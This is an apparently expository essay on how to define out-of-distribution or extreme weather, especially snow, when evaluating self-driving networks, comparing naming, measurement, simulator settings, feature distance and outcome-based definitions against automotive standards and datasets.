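A team can instead measure the conditions and call a drive nominal if every value lies within the range found in the training data. For snow, the obvious quantities are how much of the road it covers, the visibility, and the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest grip force a tyre can provide divided by the weight it carries.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats friction and visibility as separate effects of weather. Friction limits what the car can do, and visibility limits what it can detect of the road ahead. The paper notes that friction on snow-covered asphalt is half its dry value or less.

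A measurement allows finer distinctions than a name, but a friction value alone does not determine whether a road is extreme. If μ is 0.2, the tyres can provide about 0.2 × 9.8 ≈ 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The 60-metre bend in the VISTA example requires more than that at 50 km/h, but only 0.8 m/s² at 25 km/h.

The team also has to measure the same quantities during training, or it has no range to compare with. People choose these quantities because they matter to drivers and tyres, but a network may fail because of something that no instrument recorded.

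### Simulator settings

In a simulator, researchers can define nominal weather as everything up to a certain setting, such as 20% snow, and anyone with the same software can repeat the test exactly. However, the weather the simulator produces may not match the number.

This is a problem even with real water. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two facilities that spray artificial rain on test cars, CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France.

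| Facility | Rain set (mm/h) | Rain measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

A setting of 50 mm/h produced 31 mm/h at one facility and 39 mm/h at the other. The rain also varied within a facility. Xia and colleagues sampled 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared possible paths through it. At the same setting, the rain along one path was equivalent to real rain of 11.5 mm/h, and the rain along another to 8.3 mm/h.

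A higher intensity setting does not always make a sensor's task harder. Xia and colleagues describe a lidar experiment in which the number of points returned from a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops.

### Distance from the training data

This definition compares each test image directly with the training images:

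D(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

Here x is the test image, xᵢ is the i-th training image, and φ turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be its pixel values or the features that a neural network calculates from them. An image is extreme if D(x) exceeds a threshold.

Pixel distance can rate a harmless change in lighting as larger than snow that hides the road. Suppose six pixels in a row show grass, road and grass, with brightness values 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3. Stronger light that raises every value by 0.3 gives an average difference of 0.3, but the road is still brighter than the grass and its edges are as clear as before. If snow instead covers everything and the camera's automatic exposure makes it a uniform grey of 0.4, the edges disappear, but the average difference is only 0.1.

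Learned features may avoid this, but they have trouble with conditions close to the training data. Bergman and Kulaglic (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Weather-Related Road Surface Condition Classification*, trained a network to recognise dry, wet and snowy roads and then tested seven ways of detecting unfamiliar images. Two of them, including one based on distance to the nearest training images, rejected unrelated pictures, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles, almost perfectly. On pictures of slush and sun glare, neither did better than two simple methods that use only the classifier's outputs. Success on unrelated pictures is therefore little help in choosing a method to grade winter drives. Slush looks partly like a wet road and partly like a snowy one, so it may well lie between two groups of training images.

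The result also depends on which network computes the features and where the researchers set the threshold. SelfOracle, for example, calculates the threshold from the false-alarm rate that the engineers accept.

### Outcomes

Finally, researchers can call a condition extreme if the model fails in it. With a limit of one takeover per kilometre, autumn would be nominal for the Tartu networks (0.28 takeovers per kilometre) and snow would be extreme (3.2).

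This definition is circular if the aim is to measure robustness. Suppose model A fails only in snow, while model B fails in snow, rain and darkness. Model B is worse and has a longer list of extreme conditions, but both models drive well in all their nominal conditions, because any condition in which a model fails is classed as extreme.

Engineers can still use a model's failures to decide where a car should not drive. They can also avoid circularity by basing the line between nominal and extreme conditions on how well people or an older model drive in them. A new model can then do well or badly in the extreme conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues did something similar when they limited the severity of their image alterations to what they themselves could recognise.

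### What the standards offer

Standards describe weather to help a manufacturer state the conditions in which its system should work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which a company has specifically designed a system. These include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. Two of J3016's examples limit a system to "fair weather conditions" without defining the phrase.

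J3016 also allows for brief changes in conditions. In one example, a system that requires visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they are obscured, and asks a person to take over only if they disappear for longer. SAE International leaves the automated system to determine when a change is serious enough. In practice, this comes close to defining conditions by how well the system performs in them, as measured by the system itself.

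ISO 34503 (2023), a standard on test scenarios for automated driving systems, separates the operational design domain (ODD) from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain covers the conditions a system may meet where a company deploys it, and the current operational domain covers the conditions around the car at a given moment. A Denver blizzard belongs to the target domain of a taxi service there, even if the company excludes blizzards from the ODD. ISO also recommends testing outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there.

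ISO 34503 lists snowfall as a separate weather attribute, alongside air temperature, wind and rainfall. The 2022 draft required an objective measurement for every attribute. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, its developer has to state that limit instead of listing rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

The British specification PAS 1883 gives thresholds for several kinds of weather and light. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, lists these:

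| Attribute | Grades |
|---|---|
| Falling snow | Light: visibility above 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km |
| Rain (optional grades) | Light: below 2.5 mm/h; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snow on the road | No grades |
| Ambient light | Day: above 2,000 lux; night: below 1 lux; low light: between the two |
| Sun | Height above the horizon in degrees, and direction relative to the car |

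Under these grades, PAVIN's setting of 101 mm/h would count as a cloudburst and the measured 83 mm/h as violent rain. The snow grades are based on how far a person can see, because snowfall rates are hard to measure and the effect may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on surfaces. There is no scale for snow already on the ground, which probably mattered most in the Tartu test.

One of the specification's own examples shows how easily a limit can be left out. For a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist allows snow on the ground in "small depths only", but the written version of the same ODD allows snow without stating a depth limit.

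Conditions that nobody listed can also be ambiguous. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways to handle them in OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM. In restrictive mode, anything not listed is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. Similarly, if a research paper describes its training data as "summer, dry and rainy", it is unclear whether fog counts as nominal.

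An ODD describes the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate, which may differ from the conditions in its training data. A company could include light snow in the ODD of a model trained without any, or exclude snow for a model trained on plenty of it. The standards therefore provide useful terms for describing weather, but they don't determine what is out-of-distribution for a given model.

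### What road-snow datasets measure

Some datasets grade the snow on the ground, which PAS 1883 does not. Cordes and Broszio, in *Camera-Based Road Snow Coverage Estimation*, introduced RoadSC, a collection of pictures from a test track and nearby public roads in Finland. They converted camera images into overhead views of a 3.6-metre square of road, 15 metres ahead of a truck, and sorted them by hand:

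| Class | Description | Video sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fallen | Road surface hidden, few vehicles have driven over the snow | 52 |
| Fully packed | Road surface hidden under snow packed by many vehicles | 130 |
| Partially covered | Some of the road surface visible | 56 |

The classes describe how the road looks. Snow depth and density affect grip most, but Cordes and Broszio explain that measuring them requires a dedicated sensor. The partially covered class also ranges from a few white patches to an almost white road.

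A network trained on these pictures reached an F1 score of 97%, where 100% would mean no errors. But the team recorded all the fresh snow on one day, 3 February 2022, and no other class that day. The network could therefore have learned to recognise that day's light instead of fresh snow. The researchers put each video sequence entirely into either the training or the test set, but this does not rule out that possibility, because the fresh-snow sequences in both sets come from the same day.

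The classes could still help grade a driving test. At 25 km/h, two pictures per second would cover almost the whole lane, so a team could report, for example, that 70% of a route had packed snow and 30% partial cover. People would have to check the classes, because the network is poor at recognising when a picture has no snow. Cordes and Broszio compared its confidence on pictures of snow and of ordinary city streets. It was less confident about the street in only 76% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

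The pictures also don't show the verge or any falling snow. A packed road through a forest and one across a field would probably receive the same grade, although the Tartu networks could follow only the forest road.

### One lidar model under five definitions

The Tartu experiment is a good test of the five definitions because the team used the same networks on a snowy road through forest, on a snowy road between open fields, and in spring after the lidar had been moved. The table shows how each definition would probably classify these drives.

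| Definition | Snowy forest | Snowy field | Spring, lidar moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Extreme | Extreme | Nominal |
| Physical measurement | Extreme | Extreme | Nominal |
| Simulator setting | Nominal | Nominal | Nominal |
| Distance from training data | Moderately far | Far | Unclear |
| Outcome | Mostly nominal | Extreme | Extreme |

Classifying the drives by name or by measurement gives the same result here. The training data has no snow-covered roads, so both winter drives fall outside it, while the weather and grip in spring would not have been unusual. The spring case would be less certain if it were named "early spring".

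The row for simulator settings gives the setting on the assumption that the only control is the amount of falling snow, as in the simulator used to test SelfOracle, and that no snow was falling during the drives. The setting would then be zero in all three cases, even though the road was white in two.

We can only guess which conditions would count as nominal or extreme by distance from the training images, because nobody has published the calculation. In the lidar's intensity channel, the road surface changed greatly in winter and the vegetation changed little. A winter forest image contains more vegetation than a winter field image, so it should be closer to the training images. Moving the lidar shifts everything in the image slightly, which could produce a large pixel distance, but features designed to ignore small shifts might hardly change.

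Classifying conditions as nominal or extreme by outcome relies on takeovers. One mapped winter run had a single takeover in the forest, but the networks could not stay on the road between the fields. With the lidar moved, the networks needed two to four takeovers per kilometre.

Judging by name therefore gives a different result from judging by outcome in two of the three cases. It exaggerates the difficulty of the forest and misses the moved lidar. PAS 1883 could record the difference between forest and field, but as vegetation, which it classes as scenery rather than weather. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents conditions as a list of values for one time and place, which suits a route like this better than a single label for the whole drive. Even a complete list of outside conditions would omit the position of the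 lidar, but ISO 34503 covers such internal aspects of the vehicle in an annex.

The distance definition looks the most promising of the five for a case like this, but it still needs testing. Tampuu and colleagues recorded human drives in winter and spring that they did not use for training. Someone could calculate feature distances on those recordings and check whether the networks needed takeovers in the places with large distances.

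### The same snow through a camera and a lidar

A snowy road can differ greatly from the training data in camera images but only slightly in lidar data, or the reverse. White ground changes most of a camera image, while a lidar's depth image of a flat road may hardly change. In heavy snowfall, a lidar may receive many false returns from flakes that only blur the camera image.

The snow grades in PAS 1883 cannot capture this because they are based on human visibility. In a note on fog, dust and other particles, Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths people can see. An infrared lidar works outside those wavelengths, so two snowfalls with the same visibility could affect it differently.

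Raw distances from two sensors are not comparable either, because their images have different units and sizes. One solution is to divide the distance for snowy images by the distance for new summer images from the same sensor:

R = D(snow) / D(new summer)

If R were 4 for the camera and 1.5 for the lidar (invented numbers), snow would be a much larger change for the camera than for the lidar, relative to ordinary variation. The Tartu road test can't provide real evidence on this point because its camera networks received images with swapped colours.

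### Variety within nominal data and bundled conditions

Nominal driving can be varied and difficult. The Tartu training recordings were all made in daylight, but they included heavy rain and large differences in vegetation and light. A single average for nominal driving can hide these differences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network needs 0.2 takeovers per kilometre on dry roads and 1.0 in heavy rain, and that heavy rain makes up a tenth of the nominal distance. The average is

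0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 takeovers per kilometre

which equals the Tartu networks' autumn rate. A rate of 3.2 on snow is then eleven times the nominal average, but sixteen times the rate on dry roads and only about three times the rate in heavy rain. All three comparisons are correct, so a report should give the separate rates if it has enough driving to estimate them.

Averaging over nominal conditions may also hide the effect of low sun. Low sun severely affected the Finnish camera network in March, and at the same hour it can be in front of a car driving one way and behind a car driving the other. PAS 1883 therefore includes the sun's height and direction, which the label "sunny" leaves out.

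Snow usually comes with other changes, such as bare trees, low sun, cold sensors and slippery roads. If a model trained in summer fails in February, any of these may have contributed. Mallak and Maalouf's recordings have this problem because snow and winter always occur together in them. RoadSC has a similar problem because all its fresh snow comes from a single day.

A team could separate some of these changes by driving the same road shortly before and after a snowplough clears it. The trees and season would stay the same, and the light would change little, so any difference in takeovers would come mainly from the road surface. The surface affects both the image and the grip, but an open-loop test on recordings from both drives would show how much the image alone changes the steering. A drive on a cleared road during snowfall would add the effect of falling flakes.

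Yang and colleagues found in CARLA that adapting a car's safety limits to friction and adapting them to visibility had complementary benefits. This supports treating the two effects separately, although they had to add the snowy surface by hand.

### Pretraining and the meaning of unseen

If part of a driving model was trained on internet images, as the BLIP-2 networks were, those images probably included snow, even if the driving data has none. The main NoCrash model started from a network trained on ImageNet, whose categories include snowploughs and snowmobiles, so its pretraining probably included snow too, although CARLA could not render any.

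Pretraining can teach a model how snow affects driving, as well as what it looks like. Yang and colleagues point out that a vision-language model, which learns from images and text, can infer from a picture of a snowy road that grip is low. In their system, the model assesses the road surface and visibility every two seconds. These assessments determine the safety limits within which a separate controller drives the car. But the researchers also fine-tuned the model on simulated scenes with snow, so their results don't show how it would have performed with pretraining alone.

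"Unseen" can therefore mean that snow is missing from the driving data, or from every image used to train any part of the model. The first meaning is enough for a company that wants to know whether it needs recordings of driving in snow, but a claim that a network can generalise to a kind of weather absent from its training images requires the second.

Training the same network from random starting values gives a useful comparison, but it removes everything the network learned from the internet, not just what it learned about snow. A cleaner experiment would pretrain one copy on the full image collection and another on the same collection with snowy pictures removed, then train both on the same summer driving data. This would be expensive with a very large collection, and the filter would probably miss some snow in the background.

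### What a test report should state

A report on driving in unseen weather should give readers enough information to apply a different definition from the one its authors chose.

| Subject | Information |
|---|---|
| Training drives | Dates, routes, hours of driving, range of rain and light, and whether any frame shows snow |
| Pretraining | Which parts learned from other images, and whether those images are likely to include snow |
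| Falling snow | Visibility in metres, and how the team estimated it |
| Snow on the ground | Fresh, packed or partial cover along the route, and whether the road looks different from the verge |
| Grip and speed | Measured friction or a braking test, the car's speed, and who or what controlled it |
| Light | Time of day, cloud, and the sun's height and direction |
| Sensors | Position and settings, including any change since training |
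| Baseline | The same car and route without snow, as close in time as possible |
| Result | Distance and takeovers for each stretch of road, and the rule for taking over |
| Definition of extreme | The limit, and whether the team fixed it before the drives |

Most of this requires only notes and a video. Friction is the main exception, but a few low-speed braking tests would be better than nothing. The baseline is probably the best value for money, since it would also show whether a sensor had moved.

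### The case for simple labels

Despite their faults, labels such as "summer" and "snow" have advantages for a headline result. Researchers can fix them before the first drive, so nobody can change what counts as extreme after seeing where the model failed. The labels also stay the same across models. If each team used distances computed from its own network's features, the same road could count as extreme for one model and nominal for another.

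People and networks can also assign a few broad labels more reliably than many narrow ones. When Cordes and Broszio combined their three snow classes with twelve for other surfaces and degrees of wetness, the F1 score fell from 97% to 71%. Yang and colleagues had their model output categories because such models are less reliable at predicting exact numbers. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposes a simpler scheme than ISO 34503 because the standard's detail makes approaches harder to compare.

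Detailed grades also require far more driving. The Tartu networks had only seven takeovers in autumn. If the team had divided them among five combinations of light and road surface, most groups would have had one or two, too few to estimate a rate. For snow, a simple label may accurately capture what matters most, since a set of summer recordings either contains snowy roads or does not. If the team also publishes its video and sensor data, others can grade the snow more finely later.
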